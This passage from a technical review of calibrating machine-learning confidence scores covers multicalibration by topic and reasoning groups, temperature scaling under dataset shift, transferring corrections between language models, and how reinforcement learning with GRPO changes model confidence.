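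4. Choose the combination with the largest product and replace its score with u.
5. Repeat until every group's calibration error is below its limit.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.8. Of these, 400 are about medicine, and 70% of them are correct. In 300 answers, the model's written reasoning expresses doubt, and half of these are correct. Multiplying each group's share of the answers by the square of the gap between its confidence and accuracy gives 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.004 for medicine and 0.3 × 0.3² = 0.027 for doubt, so the algorithm first lowers the confidence of the doubtful answers to 0.5. This reduces the Brier score on the calibration data by exactly 0.027. Suppose also that 150 of the doubtful answers are about medicine and half of those are correct. Then 82% of the other 250 medical answers are correct, which is close to their confidence of 0.8, so correcting for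 doubt also corrects most of the error on medicine.

The limit in the last step is looser for small groups, so the guarantee is weakest for rare inputs. In Fedorova and colleagues' definition, a group's average squared error may be as large as α divided by the group's share of cases. With α = 0.001, a group containing half of all cases can have a typical error of 4.5 percentage points, but one containing 1% can have an error of 32 percentage points.

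### What multicalibration gained

Fedorova and colleagues tested the method on answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The initial score was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. They clustered the questions into 27 to 42 topic groups per dataset. They formed ten more groups by having another model read the written reasoning and answer questions such as whether it expressed uncertainty or seriously considered several answers.

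Grouping answers by reasoning made errors visible that could not be seen when they were grouped by topic alone. Among 87 answers on computer security with confidence between 70% and 80%, topic-based correction looked accurate because average confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%. But only 50% of the 34 answers for which the model had considered several plausible answers were correct, compared with 91% of the rest.

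The table gives Brier scores on held-out questions. MMLU and MMLU-Pro contain academic multiple-choice questions, and the other two contain short factual questions.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One set of bins for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
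| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

A global correction, which replaced each score with the accuracy of its bin, achieved 65–86% of the total improvement. Correcting by group added the remaining 14–35%, which is still substantial. Grouping by reasoning helped more than grouping by topic on three of the four datasets, probably because doubt and competing answers indicate difficulty better than subject matter does.

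Errors in individual topics could remain large. On PopQA, using both kinds of group reduced the average squared calibration error in the worst topic from 0.436 to 0.096, which is still a typical error of about 31 percentage points, though small samples may account for part of this error. When the researchers applied the method to detecting unsafe responses, adding 15 reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score from 0.107 to 0.102 but raised the worst topic's error from 0.068 to 0.106.

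The method needs many more labels than Platt scaling. Forty groups with ten score levels make 400 combinations. If a combination has 20 labelled answers and 80% of them are correct, its estimated accuracy has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Each label counts towards every group that contains the answer, which reduces the number of labels needed, but rare combinations remain hard to estimate. The reasoning groups also require a second model to read every answer's reasoning, both during calibration and in use. Simple text features, such as length and the frequency of words like "perhaps", gave part of the benefit without a second model. Combined with topics, they lowered the Brier score on MMLU to 0.118.

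### When groups are unknown or new

All of these group methods need a way to identify a new case's group. If nobody recorded a relevant group, its errors can go undetected within a larger group. The basic multicalibration algorithm does not correct cases outside every listed group. Adding a group that contains every case makes those cases eligible for correction, but it can make the final probabilities worse, as Fedorova and colleagues show with a small example. There, an early step gives the same score to cases that previously had different scores, and the algorithm stops before separating them again.

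With shrinkage, a new group's offset is zero, so its cases get only the shared correction. This avoids guessing an offset without data, but the shared correction can be badly wrong for the new group.

Fedorova and colleagues' tests show that a global correction can transfer badly between datasets. Qwen3-8B answered 21% of PopQA questions correctly and 83% of MMLU questions. The global correction fitted on PopQA raised the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.439. Grouping questions by topic barely helped, with a score of 0.432, because the clusters from one dataset may not describe questions in another. Grouping by reasoning kept the score to 0.240, and using both kinds of groups gave 0.269.

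This was the worst of the twelve transfers between datasets. In the other eleven, the combined correction was better than none, and in all twelve it was better than using topics alone. Using reasoning groups alone beat the combined correction in eleven of the twelve. Expressed doubt appears to still signal error on unfamiliar subjects, while offsets learned for particular topics can make the correction worse.

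## What happens to a correction when the inputs change?

Researchers can run controlled tests of this question on image classifiers, because they can blur a photograph or add fog by a set amount without changing its correct label. Ovadia and colleagues ran the best-known early tests in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). According to the summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), they found that temperature scaling works on familiar data but often fails under even a moderate shift.

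In some of these failures, the correction lowers the calibration error but leaves much of it in place, while in others it makes the model's calibration worse than it would have been without the correction. Later studies found both, and which one occurs seems to depend largely on whether the model was overconfident or underconfident before the shift.

### When a correction does harm

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older families of image models (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). Each correction was fitted on a tenth of ImageNet's validation photographs and tested on the rest, then on 97 shifted sets. Of these, 95 apply 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. The other two contain real photographs. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original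 collection procedure at a later date, and ImageNet-A contains 7,500 images chosen because a ResNet misclassifies them.

On familiar photographs, the newer models were underconfident, unlike the networks Guo and colleagues studied in 2017. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, but its ECE was 0.094, compared with 0.038 for the less accurate Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021.

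Corruption lowered every model's accuracy, but it also lowered the newer models' uncorrected ECE. A shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which here offset part of the newer models' existing underconfidence. The same thing happened on ImageNet-V2, where ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

A correction fitted on clean photographs removes underconfidence that the shift would otherwise have cancelled. For EVA, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at severity level four and by 0.034 at level five, compared with no correction. Isotonic regression and the two other corrections in the study also worsened calibration at these levels.

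Two imaginary models show the arithmetic. Each gives the same confidence to every familiar input and a lower one to every shifted input.

| | Underconfident model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs: confidence, accuracy | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.80 |
| Fitted temperature | 0.63 | 1.585 |
| Shifted inputs: confidence, accuracy | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.60 |
| Corrected confidence on shifted inputs | 0.79 | 0.75 |
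| Overconfidence without correction | 0 | 0.25 |
| Overconfidence with correction | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The correction raises the underconfident model's confidence just as the shift lowers its accuracy, and both changes push it toward overconfidence. For the overconfident model, the correction lowers confidence, but not by enough. In general, a correction does harm at a given score when the new accuracy is closer to the original confidence than to the corrected one. Here that would happen if accuracy on shifted inputs were below about 75% for the underconfident model, or above about 80% for the overconfident one.

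Hekler and colleagues don't report the fitted temperatures, but their other results mostly fit this account. Correction helped ResNet and the Vision Transformer on both sets of real shifted photographs, ImageNet-V2 and the harder ImageNet-A, though it helped less on ImageNet-A. It helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but harmed it on ImageNet-A, and it harmed EVA on both. It had little effect on the Swin Transformer anywhere. After correction, the newer models still had a lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shift.

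Bahi's tests of graph networks with noisy inputs include a more extreme reversal. On the one graph where the source temperature raised ECE, the model was underconfident by 7 percentage points at the weakest noise and overconfident by 57 at the strongest. A temperature fitted before the noise would have raised confidence when confidence needed to fall. In his simplified model, Bahi proves that extra input noise always pushes a calibrated classifier towards overconfidence.

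A developer can't tell from the type of network whether a model starts out overconfident or underconfident. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT to classify skin lesions, corrupting the images raised the ECE of both, as it had for older models on ImageNet. They suggest that the newer models' unusual pattern on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar photographs, although they did not isolate the cause. Signed overconfidence on the developer's own held-out data is a better guide. If it is negative, the correction will raise confidence, and a shift that makes the task harder could make the correction harmful.

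### When a correction is too small

New inputs can look ordinary and still be unfamiliar to a model. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained models to name a broad category, such as "dog" or "fungus", and tested them on kinds of dog or fungus absent from training. Their largest dataset, ImageNet-25, has 25 categories, with 383 kinds in training and 3,872 new ones in the test. On the new kinds, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, but its mean confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%.

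They then fitted a temperature on held-out images of the familiar kinds. The table gives the ResNet-50's ECE in percentage points.

| Dataset | Familiar kinds, uncorrected | Familiar kinds, corrected | New kinds, uncorrected | New kinds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 21.7 | 17.8 |
| Living-17 (animals) | 4.5 | 2.2 | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Nonliving-26 (objects) | 4.4 | 1.6 | 26.5 | 18.7 |
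| iNaturalist-25 (species) | 10.3 | 1.4 | 19.3 | 8.3 |

Temperature scaling lowered the error on new kinds in every dataset but did not remove it. The remaining error was 6 to 13 times as large as on familiar kinds, and a developer who checked only familiar kinds would have missed almost all of it. Su and colleagues found the same pattern in all five network designs they tried. The correction narrowed the gap between new and familiar kinds in all 20 combinations of design and dataset, but 3.3 to 19.4 points remained.

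The correction lowered the model's confidence on new kinds, but not by enough. Temperatures fitted on familiar kinds were between 1.2 and 1.7, while the new kinds needed 2 to 3. The correction helped most on iNaturalist-25, where the model was already about 10 points overconfident on familiar species, so the fitted temperature was 1.65. On ImageNet-25, where the model was nearly calibrated before the correction, the fitted temperature was only 1.2.

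A more flexible correction generally transferred worse. On three of the four datasets, vector scaling, which fits separate parameters for each category, left a larger error on new kinds than a single temperature did. On Living-17, for example, the error was 25.3 points with vector scaling and 19.6 with a single temperature.

Using labels for the new kinds, Su and colleagues could fit a temperature that reduced ECE on those kinds to between 2 and 5 points. The same temperature raised ECE on familiar kinds to about 10 points, so a developer would have to apply it only to new kinds, which are hard to recognize. On the first three datasets in the table, a confidence threshold that flags 5% of familiar images flags only 12–16% of images of new kinds, and on iNaturalist-25 it flags 6%.

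Even among new kinds, the right correction varied greatly between categories. The training data for ImageNet-25 included 117 kinds of dog, and ECE on new breeds was only 2.2 points. The data included three kinds of big cat, and on new ones accuracy fell from 96% to 5% and ECE reached 81 points. In a controlled test, Su and colleagues kept the number of training images per category fixed and raised the number of kinds from one to four. The calibration gap shrank from 31 to 23 points, which suggests that variety in the training data matters apart from the number of images.

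The shift also made the model's confidence worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. On ImageNet-25, the AUROC of confidence as a predictor of correctness fell from 0.93 to 0.78. No correction that is an increasing function of confidence can fix this, because it keeps the answers in the same order.

Su and colleagues compared new kinds with corruptions that reduced accuracy equally. The corruptions lowered mean confidence by 17.3 points, but the new kinds lowered it by only 9.9, so tests on corrupted images may understate the problem. The errors may be smaller for the pretrained models that most developers use, because the main experiments trained every network from scratch. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet reduced the uncorrected gap on ImageNet-25 from 19.2 to 12.8 points.

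### When a correction changes little on average

Lehmann and colleagues' study of satellite images combined a small correction with a severe shift. They trained simple classifiers for four tasks on top of each of 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They fitted temperatures on 400 clean images per task and then added artificial clouds. At the third of five cloud levels, mean accuracy fell from 84% to 34%.

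For the eight encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, average ECE at this level was 0.400 without correction and 0.403 with it. For seven encoders pretrained on everyday photographs, it was 0.241 without correction and 0.251 with it. On clean images, average ECE was below 0.04 in both groups. Most of the fitted temperatures were therefore probably close to 1 and could do little to reduce an error 6 to 12 times as large as the error on clean images.

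Results varied around these averages, with temperature scaling lowering ECE for six encoders and raising it for ten. The largest reduction was 0.066, for Prithvi, but its uncorrected ECE was 0.59, so most of the error remained. The largest increase was 0.069, for Swin-Tiny, which had the lowest ECE under these clouds before scaling, at 0.09. Its uncorrected ECE was 0.064 on clean images and rose little up to this cloud level, but reached 0.32 at the fifth level. The shift may have cancelled the model's underconfidence, as with EVA, but Lehmann and colleagues do not establish the cause.

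### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

Clean calibration data contains no information about how large a later shift will be, so every remedy has to get that information from somewhere else. The simplest one adds images that have nothing to do with the task. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, using photographs of textures. The steps are:

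1. Take unlabelled texture images, numbering about 10% of the calibration set.
2. Give each one a label that divides the probability equally among all the classes.
3. Add them to the ordinary calibration cases and fit the temperature as usual.

Suppose a two-class model has 0.95 confidence in its prediction for every image and is right on 90% of 1,000 familiar ones. Fitting the temperature to those images gives 1.34, which lowers confidence to 0.90. Adding 100 texture images on which the model also has 0.95 confidence, each with a label of 0.5 for both classes, raises the temperature to 1.60 and lowers confidence to 0.864. If accuracy later drops to 80% while the model's original confidence stays at 0.95, the model will be overconfident by about 6 points with the higher temperature, instead of 10 with the lower one, but the higher temperature also makes it almost 4 points underconfident on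 familiar images.

Roschewitz and colleagues ran the test on eight tasks with natural shifts, including mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains and wildlife photographs from new locations. Adding textures improved calibration under shift for single models, whether trained from scratch or fine-tuned from large pretrained networks. But it often worsened calibration on familiar data, as it did on five of the eight tasks for networks trained from scratch.

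The added data seems to matter more than the formula. Energy-based calibration, one of the methods Roschewitz and colleagues tested, was designed for shifted data and uses texture images by default, but temperature scaling did at least as well when given the same images. The results may be slightly too favorable, because they chose the 10% figure after comparing different amounts on the same tasks, including their shifted test sets.

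In ensembles of three models, whose predictions are averaged, the remedy of adding textures often worsened calibration on shifted data and worsened it more on familiar data, possibly because averaging already lowers confidence when the models disagree, and adding textures then lowers it too much. Ordinary temperature scaling of each model before averaging worked better.

This approach requires no knowledge of the new inputs, but it assumes the model will be overconfident on them. Because it lowers confidence overall, it would worsen calibration if the new inputs were easier than the familiar ones.

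### Learning temperatures from several domains

Developers who already have labelled data from several settings can learn how the right temperature varies between them. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, give the example of a diagnostic model that 20 hospitals use and a 21st is about to adopt. Fitting one temperature on the pooled data can leave large errors at individual hospitals, as the earlier mixing formula implies. Their method has four steps:

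1. Fit a separate temperature on the labelled cases from each domain, such as a hospital.
2. Record the network's internal features for every case.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the domain's temperature from a case's features.
4. For a new case, calculate a temperature from its features and divide the logits by it.

The method doesn't need to know which domain a new case comes from. Yu and colleagues tested it on corrupted ImageNet photographs, microscope images of cells from different experiments, and landmark photographs from different contributors. The table gives the average ECE per domain, in percentage points, for domains they did not use for calibration.

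| Data and network | No correction | One temperature | Temperature from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs, ResNet-50 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Cells, ResNeXt-50 | 20.7 | 11.8 | 5.1 |
| Landmarks, ResNet-50 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

The feature-based temperature beat a single temperature in all ten combinations of network and dataset, by 0.2 to 8.5 points. The result on cell images is the most encouraging, because calibrating on four domains was enough to help on 14 new ones. The landmark test is weaker evidence about shift, because Yu and colleagues divided the contributors at random, and a single temperature did no worse on the new contributors than on those used for calibration.

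This remedy requires the most knowledge in advance. Yu and colleagues expect it to work when the new domain resembles one or more of the old ones or is a mixture of them. For features unlike any in the calibration data, the regression doesn't restrict the temperature to sensible values, and the predicted temperature could even be negative. Roschewitz and colleagues call the need for several domains that reliably capture later shifts "highly impractical". That seems too strong for an organization that already has labelled cases from many sites, but it is a fair objection when the next shift is of a new kind.

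### Corrections that use feature density

Density-aware calibration, which Tomani and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs labelled data from only one domain. At several layers of the network, it measures how far a new input's features are from those of the nearest familiar inputs, and it uses these distances to adjust the temperature. An input far from familiar ones can therefore get a higher temperature than one close to them. Developers can combine the method with other corrections.

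Roschewitz and colleagues added it to several corrections, with mixed results. It helped substantially on mammograms from new scanners and had little effect on chest X-rays or on new kinds of animals and objects. On tissue slides, it worsened calibration under shift when they combined it with either of two corrections.

The subtype study gives a reason to doubt the method's assumption that inputs on which the model is overconfident will also have unusual features. Su and colleagues measured the distance from each image's features to the nearest category average, a related but simpler measure. In networks trained from scratch, new kinds scored as slightly less unusual than familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.47. Training on broad categories seems to give all dog breeds similar features, even those the network has never seen. With the pretrained network, the AUROC was 0.75, so a density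 correction might work better there. Su and colleagues add that reweighting the familiar calibration cases to resemble the new ones can't help much either, because almost none of the familiar cases resemble them.

Lehmann and colleagues report a similar problem with corrupted satellite images. They compared the features of clean and corrupted images using a similarity score that equals 1 when the arrangement of the images in feature space is unchanged. The score averaged 0.82 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.61 for the others, but the first group became more overconfident. Across encoders, higher similarity went with a larger rise in ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, though only six of the correlations were statistically significant. Stable features do not always lead to overconfidence, since one encoder, Panopticon, had stable features and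 was among the least overconfident. Still, a correction based on feature distance would have the least information to use where features hardly move.

### Estimating the new accuracy without labels

Bahi's method estimates the model's accuracy from the new, unlabelled inputs, without assuming anything about the shift in advance. It makes one estimate from the share of answers above a confidence threshold and another from the agreement between predictions when the inputs change slightly, and takes the lower of the two. It then chooses the temperature that makes average confidence equal to this estimate.

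In one simulation, the method gave an ECE of 0.100, compared with 0.191 for a temperature fitted on the source data and 0.024 for one fitted with target labels. On all five real graphs, it was worse than no correction. The worst case was a graph of product ratings, where the method estimated 81% accuracy but the true accuracy was 38%. ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.432, and this final value nearly equals the 0.43 error in the accuracy estimate. A single temperature fitted with target labels had worked on all five graphs, so the accuracy estimate was at fault.

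## What happens to a correction when the model changes?

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it states 95% confidence, and its replacement is right 93% of the time at that stated confidence. A correction that lowers 95% to 80% then makes the new model underconfident by 13 percentage points. The same thing can happen when developers train an existing model further or run it under different settings.

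When a model changes, developers can reuse the correction's fitted numbers, such as a temperature of 2.12, or repeat the fitting procedure with labelled answers from the new model. Repeating the procedure has worked much more reliably.

### Using one model's correction on another

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the fitted numbers are reused. It used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and two sets of maths word problems, GSM8K and the harder GSMHard. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then a final number. Its confidence was the average probability it gave to the tokens of that number, and this was nearly always close to 1. On GSM8K, Llama had a mean confidence of about 0.99 but got 82% of the answers right, while Qwen had a mean confidence of almost exactly 1 and got 94% right.

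They fitted an isotonic map and a temperature to each combination of model and dataset, then applied them unchanged to other combinations. The table gives the change in ECE compared with no correction, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Fitted on | Used on | ECE with no correction | Change, isotonic | Change, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | −0.003 | −0.002 |
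| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | −0.185 | −0.003 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | −0.527 | −0.318 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | +0.242 | −0.011 |

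The worst result came from using Qwen's GSM8K temperature on Llama. ECE rose to 0.824, which equals Llama's accuracy. The largest error in any bin was also 0.824, so every bin that contained answers had the same error. Confidence must have fallen to almost zero, even though 82% of the answers were correct.

A high temperature can do this because a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, and the temperature spreads the probability over all of them. With only two options, no temperature could push the favoured one below 0.5. As a simplified example, suppose the chosen token's logit is 23.7 higher than that of each of 100,000 others, which gives it a probability of 0.999995. Llama's fitted temperature of 1.82 lowers this to 0.82, and Qwen's temperature of 3.90 lowers it to 0.004. Qwen presumably needs the higher temperature because its logits are further apart,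 which would also explain why Llama's temperature had almost no effect on Qwen.

The isotonic map failed less completely, raising ECE to 0.624. The error was again the same in every bin, which means the map gave essentially all of Llama's answers a confidence of about 0.20. Qwen's confidence was so close to 1 that the map probably learned to assign low confidence to any slightly lower value, and Llama's values fell in that range.

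These collapses also cast doubt on the apparent successes. The temperature fitted to Qwen on GSMHard cut Llama's ECE on the same dataset from 0.622 to 0.304, but the errors in the bins imply that Llama's confidence had again dropped, to about 5% or less. Llama got only 35% of these questions right, so a confidence near zero was closer to its accuracy than the original 97%. On GSM8K, an easier dataset, the same temperature raised Llama's ECE to 0.830.

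### Is capability the cause?

Qwen is more accurate than Llama, but the temperatures that Ma and colleagues fitted to five models suggest that this difference in capability doesn't explain the failure. SVAMP is a third set of maths word problems, about as easy for these models as GSM8K.

| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K | Temperature, GSM8K | Temperature, SVAMP | Temperature, GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
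| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 65.0% | 1.68 | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.5% | 1.74 | 1.79 | 2.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% | 1.82 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.8% | 3.90 | 3.88 | 4.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.8% | 3.19 | 3.22 | 3.62 |

The DeepSeek model is a Llama model that its developers trained further on the output of a larger reasoning model. Accuracy on GSM8K varies by 17 points among the three Llama-based models, but their temperatures for that dataset are all between 1.68 and 1.82. Both Qwen models need temperatures about twice as high, and the more accurate of the two needs the lower one. The model's family therefore seems to matter more here than its accuracy. Five models are too few to separate the effects of family and accuracy properly, and the DeepSeek model's accuracy may understate its ability, because the model was trained to give answers in a different format.

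The temperature for one Llama-based model would probably have worked reasonably well on the others, although Ma and colleagues did not try this. But a correction for one model won't necessarily work on another from the same developer, since the estimated interval factors for Claude Opus and Claude Haiku were far apart. A replacement model may even need a correction in the opposite direction, as some newer image models do.

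Question difficulty had a more consistent effect. Every model needed a temperature 0.4 to 0.6 higher on GSMHard than on GSM8K. A developer who changes the model and the question mix at once must account for both effects.

### One constant in two forecasting systems

A correction can remain in use after the conditions in which it worked have changed, as the history of one constant shows. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates the probability of future events. Ten agents based on OpenAI's o3 search the news and make independent forecasts, and a supervising agent looks for new evidence where they disagree. Alur and colleagues found that the models hedged, giving probabilities too close to 50%. In one case, o3 calculated a more than 99% chance that a swimming record would not be broken that week, then settled on 97% to allow for unlikely events.

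To counter the hedging, the system multiplies the log-odds of the combined forecast by √3, or about 1.73. This is temperature scaling with T = 0.58, so it raises confidence, turning 0.60 into 0.67 and 0.80 into 0.92. Alur and colleagues took the constant from earlier work by Neyman and Roughgarden on combining forecasts, rather than fitting it to their own questions, to avoid overfitting.

They tested it on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a collection of yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and public datasets. The Brier score fell from 0.1140 for the plain average of ten forecasts to 0.1076. The multiplier may account for only part of that drop, because 0.1076 is also the score of the complete system, and the supervising agent alone had lowered the score to 0.1125.

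A different multiplier, 2.27, was the best in hindsight for the same questions. Alur and colleagues got a score of 0.1071 when they fitted Platt scaling to the benchmark itself, leaving out each question in turn, and 0.1104 when they fitted it to an older set of forecasting questions. Fitting to the older questions lost about half of the improvement, even though the forecasting system had not changed.

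Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested the √3 multiplier again a year later in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, as one of several comparisons for their own method. They used GPT-5.1 with web search to forecast 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. This time the multiplier raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

Raising a forecast from 80% to 92% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 86% of the time. If they happen 80% of the time, the change would worsen the expected score on those questions by 0.014.

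Murphy found that calibration gave Gemini 3.1 Pro no clear overall gain. Newer models may have stopped hedging, but the result could also reflect two other differences between the tests. The questions were new, and the first test applied the multiplier to a combination of ten forecasts, while the formula in the second applies it to a single one. A combined forecast may need pushing outwards even when each forecaster is calibrated, because if they have each seen different evidence, their average will be too cautious.

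The human forecasts in the first test support this explanation. ForecastBench includes the median forecasts of small groups of people with excellent forecasting records. On the 498 questions, a multiplier of 1.72, almost exactly √3, improved these forecasts most, so language models were not alone in needing one. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether the rise of 0.0025 could be due to chance. They also did not report what √3 does to an average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts, which would have been a closer comparison. The retest gives good reason to check √3 before applying it to a new system, but it is weak evidence about why √3 failed.

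### Refitting on the new model

Refitting the correction avoids most of these problems. In the maths study, Ma and colleagues fitted a new temperature for each of the 15 combinations of five models and three datasets, and ECE fell by 20–85% in every case. Isotonic regression also lowered it in every case, by 38–96%. For Llama-3.1-8B, 50 labelled answers were enough for a substantial improvement.

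An increase in capability can make refitting harder, though. A random sample of 50 answers from a model that is right 94% of the time contains about three errors, and those errors determine how far the correction lowers confidence. Ma and colleagues found that small calibration sets worked better on GSMHard, where errors are common, than on the easier datasets. They suggest deliberately including more wrong answers. A developer who does this has to weight the examples to match the true error rate, or the correction will make the model underconfident.

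Another approach is to train a separate model to judge the answers of many models. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on responses from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to questions from 20 benchmarks. It reads a question and an answer, estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and needs no access to the inner workings of the model that wrote the answer. On new questions answered by the same seven models, its AUROC was 0.862, compared with 0.610 for the models' own stated confidence.

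Its ability to rank answers carried over well to thirteen models that had contributed nothing to the training data (mean AUROC 0.814), but its probabilities did not. The table shows results for four of these models, before and after refitting on 100 labelled answers from each.

| New model | AUROC | ECE, no refit | ECE, Platt scaling | ECE, isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.828 | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
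| Gemma-2-9B | 0.801 | 0.282 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.825 | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 0.793 | 0.251 | 0.081 | 0.062 |

ECE on the seven familiar models was 0.107. These errors were two to three times that before the refit and below it afterward. One likely cause is a change in the base rate. The four new models are much weaker than most of those in the training data and probably make more mistakes, which the judge's estimates would not account for. A refit can correct this easily because the ranking is still good.

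The ranking transferred better when the training data covered a wider range of abilities. When Hayes and colleagues trained on the four most capable models alone, mean AUROC on eleven unseen models was 0.649. Adding answers from the weaker GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.778, and adding two more models raised it to 0.814. These additions also increased the amount of data, so the range of abilities may not explain the whole gain. The refitting test also provides little evidence about moving to a stronger model, the change developers make most often.

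### How reinforcement learning changes confidence

Further training changes a model's capability while keeping its architecture and vocabulary the same. Developers often improve a model's maths and coding with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to the same question.
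2. A program gives each response a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

If four of eight responses are right, each right one gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If all eight are wrong, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from the question, however confident it was. The reward also doesn't depend on confidence, so the model isn't rewarded for keeping some probability on alternatives when it is unsure.

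This can raise confidence faster than accuracy. Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each of a set of new questions, and always gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.80. The favoured answer is right on 70% of the questions. If the model picks answers at random according to these probabilities, its accuracy is 62% and its average confidence (the probability it gives the answer it picks) is 68%. Now suppose training raises the probability of the favoured answer to 0.98 on every question without changing which answer is favoured. Accuracy rises to 69%, while average confidence rises to 96%.

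A temperature fitted before this training would be far too low afterwards. The fitted temperature would have been 1.64, which lowers a confidence of 0.80 to 0.70, the share of favoured answers that are right. After training, the same temperature lowers 0.98 only to 0.92, although favoured answers are still right 70% of the time. Correcting that would take a temperature of 4.6.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed this kind of change when they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems. Mean confidence, based on the model's token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its standard deviation fell from about 0.08 to 0.03, so the model gave all its answers nearly the same score. ECE can fall during training just because accuracy rises, so they also measured a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This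 measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American maths competition.

The exact size of the effect is doubtful. Calibration error can't be smaller than mean confidence minus accuracy, so if mean confidence was 0.88 and calibration error was 0.312, the model got at least 57% of the answers right before training. In a separate study, the same model got 25% right on this test. The confidence and calibration error figures may therefore come from different sets of questions.

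Ma, Wen and colleagues also try to explain the effect mathematically, arguing that training for accuracy alone ends with all the probability on one correct response. That conclusion is too strong, because when a question has several correct responses, any division of the probability among them earns the same maximum reward. The argument shows only that the reward does not prevent the probability from concentrating on one response.

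Their second result concerns models that are already overconfident. If correct responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, an update that shifts probability towards correct responses also raises average confidence, but calibration requires lowering it. This explains why it is difficult to train for accuracy and calibration at once. However, their derivation treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target, so it leaves out that higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

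### Evidence that training need not worsen calibration

In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) report figures for Qwen3-8B before and after 120 steps of GRPO on the same maths training set. They asked the model to state its confidence in words. AIME 2025 is the following year's competition.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Stated confidence before | Stated confidence after | ECE before | ECE after |
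|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 25.0% | 43.0% | 0.972 | 0.956 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.7% | 33.0% | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.790 | 0.646 |

Accuracy rose by 14 to 18 points, while stated confidence fell slightly. The model remained extremely overconfident, but less so than before, perhaps partly because its stated confidence had almost no room to rise. Its confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC on AIME 2024 rising from 0.587 to 0.877. Each test has only 30 problems, although the model answered each one ten times.

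Confidence based on token probabilities was also much lower in this study, averaging 0.668 on AIME 2024 after training. Ma, Wen and colleagues report values above 0.98 on the same benchmark for a similarly trained model. The difference probably comes from how each study calculates confidence. It seems that reinforcement learning can change what a score means, but that the direction and size of the change depend on the measure of confidence as well as on the training.

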